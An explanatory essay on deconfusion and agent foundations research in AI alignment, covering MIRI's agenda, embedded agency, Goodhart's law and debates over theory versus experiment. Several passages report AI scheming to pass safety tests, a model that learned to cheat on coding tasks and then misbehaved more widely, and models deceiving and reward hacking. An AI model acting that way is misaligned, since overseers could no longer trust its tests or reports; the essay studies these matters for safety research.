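# Deconfusion research in AI alignment: its aims and how its progress is judged

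## What deconfusion means and where the programme came from

Deconfusion is research that makes it possible to think coherently about a topic, whether or not it yields a usable tool. The term comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. Researchers in that field constantly use words such as "agent", "goal" and "optimisation", but have no agreed, exact account of what they mean. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began using "deconfusion" in November 2018 as a name for its attempts to provide one.

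MIRI's 2018 research update, published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, defines deconfusion as enabling people to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten, he could not understand how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides would give 8 = 0. He wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were equally confused. By twenty, he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and other mathematicians developed after 1700, and he was no longer confused.

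Cantor's central move was to replace the vague question "how many?" with a test, under which two collections have the same size if their members pair off with none left over. If eight extra objects are added to the counting numbers, the enlarged collection can still be paired with the original: the extra objects go with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on. Adding eight therefore leaves the size unchanged, as does adding eighty, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer and the child's subtraction is not a legitimate step. Soares at twenty had better concepts than the mathematicians of 1700, though he was no cleverer, because clear concepts can pass from one person to another. He made the same point with an example from physics. Michael Faraday's intuitions about electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, and James Clerk Maxwell turned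 them into a few lines that other physicists could use.

A puzzle from the same update illustrates this sort of confusion in alignment. Soares suspected that some dangers arise only when an AI system reasons about the real world, rather than about a board, as the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo do. He could not say precisely what the difference is. A system doesn't need to have the true description of the universe among the possibilities it considers, since ancient hunter-gatherers reasoned well about the world with no notion of physical law. Perhaps it needs to build small representations of reality, but then someone has to explain why a belief in forest spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Soares took his difficulty as a sign that nobody could yet state that part of the alignment problem precisely, and he thought such problems should be stated before anyone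 builds very powerful AI.

### Alignment, agents and expected utility

Definitions of alignment vary in how demanding they are. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein reserved "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. An AI that faithfully carried out a poisoner's instructions would meet the 2018 standard but not the 2014 one. Both standards presuppose some understanding of what it means for a machine to pursue a goal.

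An agent, in the ordinary technical sense, is anything that takes in information and chooses actions so as to bring about results it favours. The standard account of how an ideal agent chooses is expected utility maximisation. Each possible outcome *o* gets a score *U(o)* on a fixed scale of value. The agent weights the scores by how probable each outcome is given an action *a*, adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total:

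*EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)*

Suppose the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and an agent scores staying dry with free hands at 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella at 8, and getting wet at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so the agent takes it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces this idea from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 measured value by an internal quantity, utility, instead of money, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its axioms in 1944. AI researchers then borrowed the theory when they needed a definition of intelligence.

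Soares and Fallenstein objected that the formula is not a full specification. In the umbrella case, a person outside the problem supplied the actions, outcomes and numbers, but an AI system acting in the world has to find these for itself. The formula does not specify which possible worlds the system should consider or what probabilities it should assign them. It also does not define which actions are "available" to a deterministic program that will in fact take exactly one, or what it means to ask what *would* happen if the program took another.

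### The 2014 agenda

Those questions recur throughout the agenda, which MIRI released in December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein began from three challenges: to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct it, since early designs will contain mistakes. They held that confidence in such a system requires a precise statement of the problem it is meant to solve and an explanation of why the system solves it. Work on the statement could start at once, but the explanation has to wait until a practical system exists.

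Four of the agenda's six topics concern reliability. Work on realistic world-models is about how an agent could learn about a universe that contains it, and how it could locate a goal stated in human terms, such as an amount of diamond, in whatever model of physics it learns. Decision theory is about what makes an action the best one available. Logical uncertainty is the uncertainty of a reasoner who has the information needed to answer a question but not the time to work out the answer. For example, a reasoner may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still be unable to tell which chute the ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, whose moves one cannot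 compute in advance because an agent whose moves one could compute would not be smarter.

The remaining two topics are corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating it, and value learning. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated a problem with value learning by imagining a system trained on data that label happy humans as good. The simplest rule that fits the data may be that people value human-shaped things displaying happiness, and the system might then build animatronic figures.

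The choice of topics followed stated criteria. A problem had to allow immediate progress, bear on alignment in particular, and be one that people could not safely hand over to an AI. It also had to be one that few others were studying, which ruled out program verification despite its importance. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that decision theory and logical uncertainty could look like general AI theory, and that progress on them might make intelligent systems easier to build as well as easier to align.

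The agenda originally had a different title. A note dated July 2016 in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains that the new name, which includes "agent foundations", was meant to distinguish the work from a second agenda on machine-learning systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the institute would divide its research time about equally between the two. "Agent foundations" has since become the usual term for the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how ideal or bounded ones reason and act.

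### Embedded agency

In the same month as the deconfusion update, two MIRI researchers recast the agenda around a single difficulty. *Embedded Agency*, in its later paper version (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), illustrates it by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of it in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has no controller.

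Existing theory describes Alexei well, most fully in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each program of length *ℓ* a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> so that simple worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so it is always larger than the worlds it reasons about and different in kind from them, whereas an embedded agent is part of its world and smaller than it. For years, the arguments that AIXI fails as a model of embedded agents were informal. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state the alleged failures rigorously and prove that they occur, concentrating on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

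Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four areas and insist that these are aspects of one problem.

*Decision theory.* Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it knows itself well enough to be certain which bill it will take, the probability of its taking the other is zero, and the formula for what would follow from that other choice divides zero by zero. Using logical proofs instead of probabilities does not easily fix this. Suppose a program searches for proofs about what each choice would earn it, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If there were a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", the program would find it and take the $5. Both halves of the sentence would then be true, the first because the program gets $5 and the second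 because logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true. So a proof of the sentence would guarantee its truth, and by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any sentence that provably has this feature is itself provable. Given enough time to search, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Embedded world-models.* An exact model of the world would have to include the agent itself, so the agent would have to contain a model as large as itself. An agent's beliefs can also affect the world they describe, which can make them impossible to get right. For example, a map of an unfinished road will always be wrong if the builders see it and lay the road so as to contradict it.

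*Robust delegation* is the problem of how an agent that can improve itself or build a successor should hand its goals to something more intelligent than itself. The successor's task is no easier. It is like helping a toddler get what it wants, when the toddler's wishes may rest on ideas that make no sense and the right questions can make it appear to want almost anything.

Subsystem alignment is the problem of making a system's parts serve the goals of the whole. A system for building houses might create a subsystem to build stairs. If the subsystem's only goal is to build stairs, whether or not they suit the house, the two will conflict. This can also happen by accident when a search through many possible programs finds one with its own goals.

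The first three areas cover the six topics of 2014, with logical uncertainty now under world-models, and corrigibility and value learning under delegation. Subsystem alignment had no heading of its own in the earlier list. The attitude changed more than the topics did. Soares and Fallenstein had listed things that would be useful to know for aligning AI, while Demski and Garrabrant presented a mystery about how the world works and compared their work to science rather than engineering. They used the choice between two banknotes to show that the concept of choosing, as theorists now formalize it, fails when the chooser is part of the world. They did not expect a real AI to get that choice wrong, but they thought developers would be in a bad position if they were building powerful systems with such flawed concepts.

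### A programme and an activity

"Deconfusion" can now mean either the branch of alignment research that MIRI described in 2018 or, more broadly, the same kind of work in any domain. Demski records both senses in *Deconfusion*, a 2021 entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers.

Adam Shimi makes the fullest case for the broad sense in *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021). His doctoral thesis on distributed computing had puzzled his colleagues because it contained hardly any of the new algorithms or impossibility results they expected. Mostly he took an existing formalism, worked out exactly how it related to the models other people used, and showed what it left out. He later decided that this had been deconfusion. On his account, to deconfuse an idea is to reduce it to better understood ideas with some application in mind. The application may be just curiosity, but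 it determines which version of the idea is worth having, so there is no need to look for the concept's essence. It is a sign that an idea needs deconfusing when people contradict themselves from one occasion to the next, slide between meanings of a word without noticing, or argue at length without finding the point they disagree about.

Shimi sorts the results of deconfusion into handles, languages and translations. A handle clarifies one concept. It can be a mathematical definition, such as Alex Turner's definition of power-seeking, but a list of examples or even a story may be enough. A language provides the terms people use to build handles. A translation links a confusing subject to a clearer one, as when Claude Shannon showed that electrical circuits could be treated as Boolean logic.

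This account distinguishes deconfusion from distillation, which is rewriting early results so that others can learn and use them quickly. Someone who does not understand a subject that a good textbook explains needs the textbook and some time. Soares's infinity story includes both cases, since the ten-year-old could have found the missing concepts in a library, but nobody had yet developed the ones that the mathematicians of 1700 needed. Shimi would count only the work of developing those new concepts as deconfusion. Soares, who cared a great deal about passing concepts on, did not make this distinction.

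Deconfusion also differs from fundamental research, although MIRI's example led many people to equate the two. Shimi argued that prosaic alignment, which means aligning systems built with present machine-learning methods, needs deconfusion just as much. For instance, several of Paul Christiano's proposals depend on an overseer that knows everything the model it oversees knows, and it is far from clear what that means. Conversely, much fundamental research takes its definitions as settled and proves things with them.

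When the researcher Steven Byrnes asked in the comments whether any good alignment work fell outside the term, Shimi answered that proposed solutions did, and classed them as problem solving. One example was debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He counted the definition of power-seeking as deconfusion, but Turner's use of it as problem solving. A single research project can therefore include both kinds of work, and may move between them more than once.

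The broad sense of "deconfusion" is useful, but it makes the record harder to judge. By May 2026, the posts filed under *Deconfusion* on the forum LessWrong ranged from ethics to the purpose of trade. A good definition of power-seeking counts as a success in this broad sense, but it gives little reason to think that Emmy's puzzles have answers or that MIRI's programme was the way to find them.

MIRI has changed course, and the programme now belongs mostly to small groups and individuals. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes plans for a five-day conference of about 35 people in Pittsburgh in March 2026, the third in its series. The 2026 posts under *Agent Foundations* on LessWrong include Vanessa Kosoy's work on the theory of learning and Sam Eisenstat's on a theory he calls condensation. Alex Altair's Dovetail fellowship brings in newcomers. Demski announced his departure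 from MIRI in 2024 and still writes on the subject. The newest organisation, AIXI Labs, started in July 2026 and names deconfusion about intelligence, corrigibility and alignment among its longer-term aims. One of its job advertisements lists Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar as the core team. Wyeth now thinks very powerful AI may arrive quite soon, and is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards more direct safety research.

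## Why some researchers want foundations before engineering

Wyeth's turn towards direct safety research is one answer to a question that still divides the field. The forum page *Agent Foundations* notes that some people think alignment requires working out the basic confusions about agents, while others prefer more prosaic approaches. Those who want foundations first have several reasons, which they have mostly given separately. Many appear in MIRI's 2018 update. Others come from essays by Soares, by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and by John Wentworth, an independent researcher. Together they make an argument with five premises:

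1. The more strongly a system optimises, the more precisely its makers have to aim it.
2. Present concepts of goals, agents and optimisation are too vague for that precision.
3. Developers can build very powerful AI anyway, because trial and error works without understanding.
4. Some of the missing insights have to come one after another, so a crowd of researchers cannot make up for a late start.
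5. The first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again.

If all five are true, researchers should be working on foundations now, and should ideally finish before anyone builds the systems in question.

### Why stronger optimisation needs a more exact target

MIRI asserts the first premise in its update without much argument. Wentworth argues for it in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He starts from a deliberately simple plan where people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to bring about the good ones. The plan has two faults. People will label some bad things as good. The system may also learn a goal that matches the labels during training but not elsewhere, much as people use contraception although evolution selected their ancestors for having children. Neither fault looks disastrous, because things that look good to people usually are good.

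Such an approximate goal becomes a problem when a powerful system pursues it very hard. Wentworth cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. In a story he retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, so it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel.

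A measure can fail in this way even if it is almost always right. Suppose an AI system searches for plans, and people rate each plan by how good it seems. For 999 plans in every 1,000, the rating equals the plan's true value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The remaining plan is a sham. It is worth 0, but it looks so impressive that people rate it 11. The system examines *n* plans at random and carries out the one with the highest rating. It gets something of value only if it meets no shams, and the best of *n* honest plans is worth 10*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The average true value of the chosen plan is therefore:

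*V(n) = 0.999<sup>n</sup> × 10n / (n + 1)*

| Plans searched | Average rating of chosen plan | Average true value | Chance of meeting a sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 1% |
| 30 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 3% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 11.0 | 0.0 | over 99.9% |

Searching more plans improves the outcome up to about 30 plans. Beyond that, the chosen plan's true value falls while its rating keeps rising, and a system that searches 10,000 plans almost always picks a sham. Checking the ratings beforehand would probably not have exposed the problem, since someone who checked 100 random plans would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no error.

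The collapse depends on the shams getting high ratings. If their ratings were scattered between 0 and 10 like those of the other plans, the top-rated plan would be a sham only one time in 1,000, however many plans the system searched. Strongly optimising an imprecise goal is dangerous when the worst mistakes also get the highest ratings, which is more likely if the system can design plans to impress the people rating them.

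Wentworth allows that some measures can work. His example is a secure electronic device that leaks a faint radio signal. If its engineers only ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, an eavesdropper could still learn something from more complicated statistics. For example, if an internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak equals its square, the correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel. Yet the leak reveals whether the signal is 0, which is about 0.92 bits of information. If the engineers instead ensure that the leak and the signal have zero *mutual information*, a quantity that captures every kind of statistical dependence, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signal from the leak. Wentworth calls a formulation that withstands this sort of pressure a "True Name", and he thinks alignment needs True Names for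 things like goals, optimisation and perhaps human values.

In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, one reader objected that nobody can confirm that a real device leaks exactly zero information. Another replied that engineers plan for tolerances, and suggested looking for more cases in which someone had found an effectively perfect measure, rather than judging by a single case.

Wentworth himself raises a harder problem. Factories now make good nails, mainly because of competition and reputation, and they did so long before anyone had robust mathematical models of either. Kurth-Nelson (2024) argues more generally that proxies fail less severely when the pool of agents is diverse and changing. So people can sometimes escape Goodhart's law without an exact concept. Wentworth answers that people also repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often disastrously, and that without the theory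 it is hard to tell which parts of a design matter. This answer is strong only if alignment allows fewer mistakes than markets did.

### The rocket, Faraday and the choice of stories

The best-known defence of the second premise is Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (October 2018), set in a world where people have aircraft and basic rockets but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that nobody knows how to get a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso suggests pointing the nose at the Moon and steering on the way. Beth replies that the right path is probably not straight, and that nobody can yet describe *any* path that would work, even for a simplified rocket.

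Beth's institute is trying to work out how fast an ideal cannon, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, would have to fire a ball for it to circle the Earth forever. Alfonso points out that nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but argues that anyone who knew how to land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that her colleagues can't solve it. The problem is also exact enough for one person to show another where an answer goes wrong. Alfonso's rocket, by contrast, has so many unspecified fins and rudders that he can always say it would not fail in the way she describes.

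The cannonball stands for MIRI's own simplified puzzles. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay with the same analogy, responds to sceptics who often asked what exactly would go wrong with the rocket if nobody developed calculus. Would the pilot fail to add up tiny vectors fast enough? The essay replies that in alignment, as with the rocket, the gap was in what the designers understood. MIRI was not picturing a particular AI that crashes because it lacks a theory of logical uncertainty.

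The dialogue explains well why someone might work on a problem that no real system will face, but it doesn't show that AI is in the same position as Alfonso's rockets. Yudkowsky's readers know that calculus and Newton's laws exist, but nobody knows whether agency has an equally clean theory. Quintin Pope argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that rocketry and computer security are poor analogies for machine learning. He thought raising children was a closer comparison, because a model in training doesn't face adversaries as much as a computer network does, and parents manage without a security expert's habits of mind.

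MIRI also had more direct evidence for the second premise. Soares wrote that he had to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining what he meant by "optimization" and "aiming". Demski and Garrabrant could point to standard models of rational action that fail when the agent is part of its environment. This is good evidence of a gap in the theory but weaker evidence of a problem in practice, since engineers have often worked successfully with ideas they could not define, as when they built steam engines before thermodynamics was developed.

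Soares used Faraday and Maxwell to explain what better concepts would add. On his account, electromagnetism began to develop quickly and properly only once researchers could pass on Faraday's intuitions accurately. Soares's more extreme example is Archimedes, who could solve some calculus problems by intuition. No one could reliably learn the method from him, and calculus was not developed for almost two thousand years.

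By contrast, Conjecture's *Methodological Therapy* emphasises that Faraday found the main principles of electromagnetism without formalising anything, through careful experiments and by picturing lines of force. The two accounts agree on the facts, but if Maxwell needed Faraday's experiments before he had anything to formalise, the history supports doing both kinds of work, and possibly doing the experiments first.

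Success stories like Maxwell's are also easy to cherry-pick, since other theorists built elaborate systems that led nowhere. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a June 2026 post, gives the example of the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who built on Freud's ideas about the unconscious and wrote about the self in graphs and algebraic symbols. By the time he published them in 1966, other researchers had spent nearly a decade on the work that became cognitive science. The notation made Lacan's theory look rigorous but gave it little predictive power, and the post warns that theories of agency could have the same problem.

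Thomas Kwa, who had worked on a research team with Soares, gave an example from biology in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*. In the 1940s and 1950s many people tried to explain life from first principles. John von Neumann designed an abstract machine that could copy itself and worked out that heredity must be digital, but got no further. Crick, Franklin and Watson used X-ray data to find the structure of DNA, and Kwa thought almost all progress in biochemistry since had come from experiment. He suggested that intelligence might be similar.

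A reader trained in neuroscience replied with the example of Erwin Schrödinger, who argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal", stable enough to last and irregular enough to carry information. This idea guided the search for DNA. Another reader objected that DNA in cells is not a crystal, so Schrödinger was right about the irregularity but partly wrong about the stability. Neuroscience seemed to offer the opposite lesson to Kwa's. After a century of increasingly detailed measurement, many neuroscientists think they understand very little, and the first reader blamed the lack of a theory for judging which facts matter.

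The usual remedy for cherry-picking is to look at more cases. *Thinking through Historical Cases*, a blog post on the philosophy of science, accepts this but adds that someone still has to decide which cases are relevant. In reply to a critic, Kwa agreed that physics and biology each went through an early phase when they mainly lacked theory, and said that experiment and engineering became the bottleneck later. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI is still in that early phase, and more historical examples such as Maxwell or DNA cannot settle this.

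### Building first, starting late and failing once

MIRI supported the third premise with the example of evolution, which produced human intelligence by trial and error without any model of what it was producing. Evolution selected genes for how well they spread, but the resulting humans pursue ice cream and video games. Soares feared that developers who train AI by trial and error would similarly get systems with internal goals that nobody chose.

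Events since 2018 support the first part of this. Developers have made AI far more capable by training large neural networks, without a theory of agency to guide them. The comparison is less convincing as a prediction about goals, because developers can repeatedly inspect a model, test it in unusual situations and adjust it to correct what they find before they release it, whereas nobody did this with the brains that evolution produced.

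The fourth premise is about time. Soares distinguished research that can be divided among many people from "serial" work, which seems to require one person to spend years on a problem. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats his two examples, Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Kwa, though generally in favour of collecting data, conceded a similar point about Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz worked out its central equations between 1892 and 1904, but nobody understood what they meant until 1905. The missing step was a new way of looking at results that physicists already had.

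These examples show that some insights took one person a long time, but they don't rule out that another arrangement could have produced them faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer, the effort available or the means of dividing the work and combining the results. Those means can improve, and Epoch AI gives teams of AI agents as an example. Better tools may therefore change how much of alignment theory is serial. Even if much of it is serial, that is a reason to start early, and experimenters do not have to wait.

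The fifth premise matters most, because without it people could learn from their mistakes as they did with nails. Wentworth notes that both faults in his simple plan would look fine at first glance. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes a worse possibility, in which an AI schemes by behaving well to pass safety tests and then acting dangerously after release. If an AI could do this, tests that found no bad behaviour would be very weak evidence of safety. Developers would then want reasons to trust the system that do not depend on how it behaves in tests, and a theory might provide them.

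The real Moon landing complicates both sides' arguments. Apollo 11 put people on the Moon at the first attempt, after engineers had rehearsed almost every part of the journey on earlier flights. People can evidently get something difficult right the first time by practising on easier versions. But the Apollo engineers could use Newton's mechanics to work out how the rehearsals related to the landing, and Yudkowsky withheld that theory from his characters.

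### Four different cases for the same research

People who accept these premises can still disagree about what the research is supposed to produce. Issa Rice and David Manheim tried to clarify this disagreement in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022). "Highly reliable agent designs" is another name for the research programme that MIRI championed. Rice and Manheim read published and informal writings, consulted some of the people involved, and found four arguments for the programme, which participants had often confused with one another.

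The most modest case is *incidental utility*, the claim that the research has some value for safety. For instance, the researcher Wei Dai argued that decision theory helps people understand AI failures caused by flawed decision procedures. This claim is easy to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer the research to anything else. Like the other three cases, it also faces the objection that better theories of intelligence may help people build dangerous AI sooner. Dai gave this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

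The *deconfusion* case is much stronger. Its claim is that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI while people are so confused about minds and agency, and that becoming less confused would help them predict, detect and fix problems. The research need not end in an exact theory. Demski, a MIRI researcher who argued this way, did not think there was a "true" rationality or decision theory to discover, but he was still confused and thought that safety work was fairly hopeless in that state. Against this case in particular, Richard Ngo pointed out that other work, including safety research on machine learning, also reduces confusion, and Rohin Shah argued that a rough theory cannot support the many steps between it and a working AI system.

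The *precise specification* case is that the research should yield a theory exact enough for people to build an agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons. Demski thought this would eventually be possible, though he did not necessarily claim to be working towards it. Shah doubted that theories of rationality could ever be so precise. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that they would be usable, observing that AIXI was very close to this kind of work and did not seem to have been applicable to real systems.

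The *prediction* case is for a theory that could roughly predict what any agent would do, including an opaque neural network trained by someone else. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for this, although critics sometimes assumed that MIRI did. Wentworth did argue for it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to the laws governing individual particles but lets physicists predict things they could never calculate particle by particle.

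Rice and Manheim distinguish the last two cases in logical notation. *P(x)* means that people can understand and predict the AI system *x* well enough. Precise specification requires a theory under which *P(x)* is true of at least one advanced system (∃*x* *P(x)*), while prediction requires a theory under which it is true of all of them (∀*x* *P(x)*). The first theory would be enough if developers agreed to build only the system it describes, but the second would be useful even if they built something else.

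If Goodhart's law means that a goal has to be exact before a powerful system can safely pursue it, a rough theory that only makes people less confused will not provide such a goal. Wentworth's argument therefore seems to require an exact theory of at least some concepts. A defender of deconfusion research can reply that people who understood the problem better might find a way to avoid such strong optimisation, though that would be a different plan from giving a powerful system an exact goal.

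Rice and Manheim also say that the programme deserves priority only if AI safety matters, at least one of the three stronger cases succeeds, and safety research on machine learning, its main rival, is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Aligning AI step by step

The rival view is that people can align AI the way they have made most technologies work, by building a system, testing it, fixing what went wrong, and applying what they learned to a slightly stronger one. A theorist may spend years on a mistaken definition without discovering the mistake, whereas an experimenter often finds out in days. Experiments also study systems that already exist. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls Demski and Garrabrant's agenda highly speculative because it aims to make the risks manageable by first achieving entirely new breakthroughs on very old puzzles about self-reference.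 The paper's own proposal also uses mathematics, but it relies on established notation and engineering techniques. It adds a safety layer to an agent, with an input that lets people force the agent to switch itself off.

Anthropic provided a good example of the step-by-step method in 2025. Its researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. They found a failure that few people expected and a partial remedy for it, without a theory of agency.

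Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they comply with their developers' specifications. This improvement continued even after people could no longer reliably supervise models at scale, partly because models were not showing very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use some models to monitor others. Barak called this perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far.

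Barak thinks alignment needs ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend, rather than one clever idea. He thinks finding them will take many rounds of experiment, and he expects AI to help with those experiments but not to do the job alone. If he is right, the rocket story is misleading, because alignment does not depend on a missing theory comparable to calculus.

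Barak also says that alignment is improving, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes that come with more capable models. Models still deceive people, give way to deliberate attacks and engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. They are far from the reliability and security that high-stakes uses demand. Researchers have mostly studied how one model behaves in one conversation, but now have to deal with systems of vast numbers of agents. Barak's graphs are "fake" in the sense that they illustrate his informed judgement rather than plot measurements.

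Someone who wants foundations first can accept nearly all of this and still worry. Compliance with a specification is a measure, and reward hacking is Goodhart's law in practice. A measure that has matched the true goal in every test so far may still fail under a harder search, as the ratings in the table do after looking perfect in a small sample. Barak admits that today's models are often aware of their situation, and that if they began to scheme, developers would find it hard even to measure their alignment.

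The two sides therefore differ most over how far evidence from present systems applies to later ones. In the comments on the post about continental philosophy, one reader argued that nobody can experiment on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before it exists. Another replied that present systems give information about the kind of superintelligence people are heading towards. The first reader answered that an AI might invent a new kind of AI, so the eventual superintelligence might not resemble today's systems. A further reply was that the outcome will probably still depend on the systems people build on the way, which makes them worth studying. Experiments have the better record on systems people can test. The theorists have pointed to a real limit on what testing can show, but they have not yet shown that their own research would overcome it.

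### From an argument for research to an argument for delay

In 2018 MIRI treated its argument as a reason for haste, which Soares called essential. He thought it quite possible to resolve enough of the confusion before anyone built human-level AI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* reports that by 2024 MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. Someone who still accepts the five premises but no longer expects the theory to arrive soon can keep foundations ahead of engineering only by slowing the engineering down.

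People now make this argument openly. In the June 2026 discussion, the reader who doubted that experiments could tell us much about superintelligence defended agent foundations as the only work that might let people coexist with it. The same reader thought that preventing anyone from building superintelligence until these problems were solved would be even more valuable. The critical post's author agreed, and ranked regulation far above either kind of technical safety work.

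There was less agreement about what should happen during the delay. The author imagined a treaty that froze AI at the level of the models then available and allowed the next model only when people were sure it was aligned. The author thought ordinary experimental work could then play a large part, since it should be much easier to guarantee that one model is aligned than to guarantee it for all possible models. Another reader disagreed, arguing that nobody knows how to prove that even one model is aligned, and that no test of behaviour can rule out a model that behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. If the treaty required proof, foundational work would still have to come first.

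Barak thinks the worst news is that governments and institutions are not preparing for AI, whether for its uses in biology and hacking or for its effects on jobs and democracy. He calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause, and it does not depend on any theory of agency. He still thinks a pause is impractical, and he is not confident that governments would use the time well. A delay that lasts until the theory is ready also may never end if no such theory exists. The reader who put prevention first accepted that consequence, saying that if the only choices are useless theory and useless experiments, people should shelve the whole enterprise indefinitely.

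## How a vague concept is turned into a formal one

How long such a delay would have to last depends partly on how people turn vague concepts into exact ones. They have no agreed method for this, but researchers' accounts of their work overlap, and together they suggest a procedure:

1. Notice that a word leads people into contradictions.
2. Collect cases where the word clearly applies and cases where it clearly does not.
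3. Ask what program would solve the problem with unlimited computing power.
4. List the conditions that an answer has to meet.
5. Find a definition that meets them, or prove that none can.
6. Check the definition against new cases.
7. Distil the result.

People often have to go back to an earlier step, and some useful work stops well before the end.

The word "confirm" shows how the contradictions arise. Two rules about it sound reasonable. The first is that if a theory implies something that turns out to be true, this confirms the theory. The second is that whatever confirms a theory also confirms everything the theory implies. Together, these rules would let any observation confirm anything, as the philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out in 1945. For example, the claim that a coin will land heads *and* the Moon is made of cheese implies that the coin will land heads. If the coin does land heads,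 this confirms the whole claim by the first rule, and therefore confirms that the Moon is made of cheese by the second.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap avoided the paradox by separating two meanings of "confirms", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains. Evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H* absolutely if it leaves *H* with a probability above some threshold. It confirms *H* incrementally if it makes *H* more probable than before, so that *P(H | E) > P(H)*. Suppose the chance that the Moon is made of cheese is one in a million. The combined claim then has a probability of one in two million before the toss and one in a million after the coin lands heads. The toss has confirmed the combined claim incrementally, in line with the first rule, but the chance that the Moon is made of cheese is unchanged. The second rule holds only for absolute confirmation, and the toss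 hasn't made the combined claim probable enough for that. The paradox came from applying both rules to the same word, when each is right about a different meaning of it.

### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap called this kind of replacement *explication*. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) quotes a 1950 passage in which he required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. A fruitful concept is one that is useful for further work, such as stating general laws. Carnap's two concepts of confirmation do well on all four requirements. They fit much of what scientists already say, have exact definitions, connect the subject to the rest of probability theory, and need nothing more complicated than a conditional probability.

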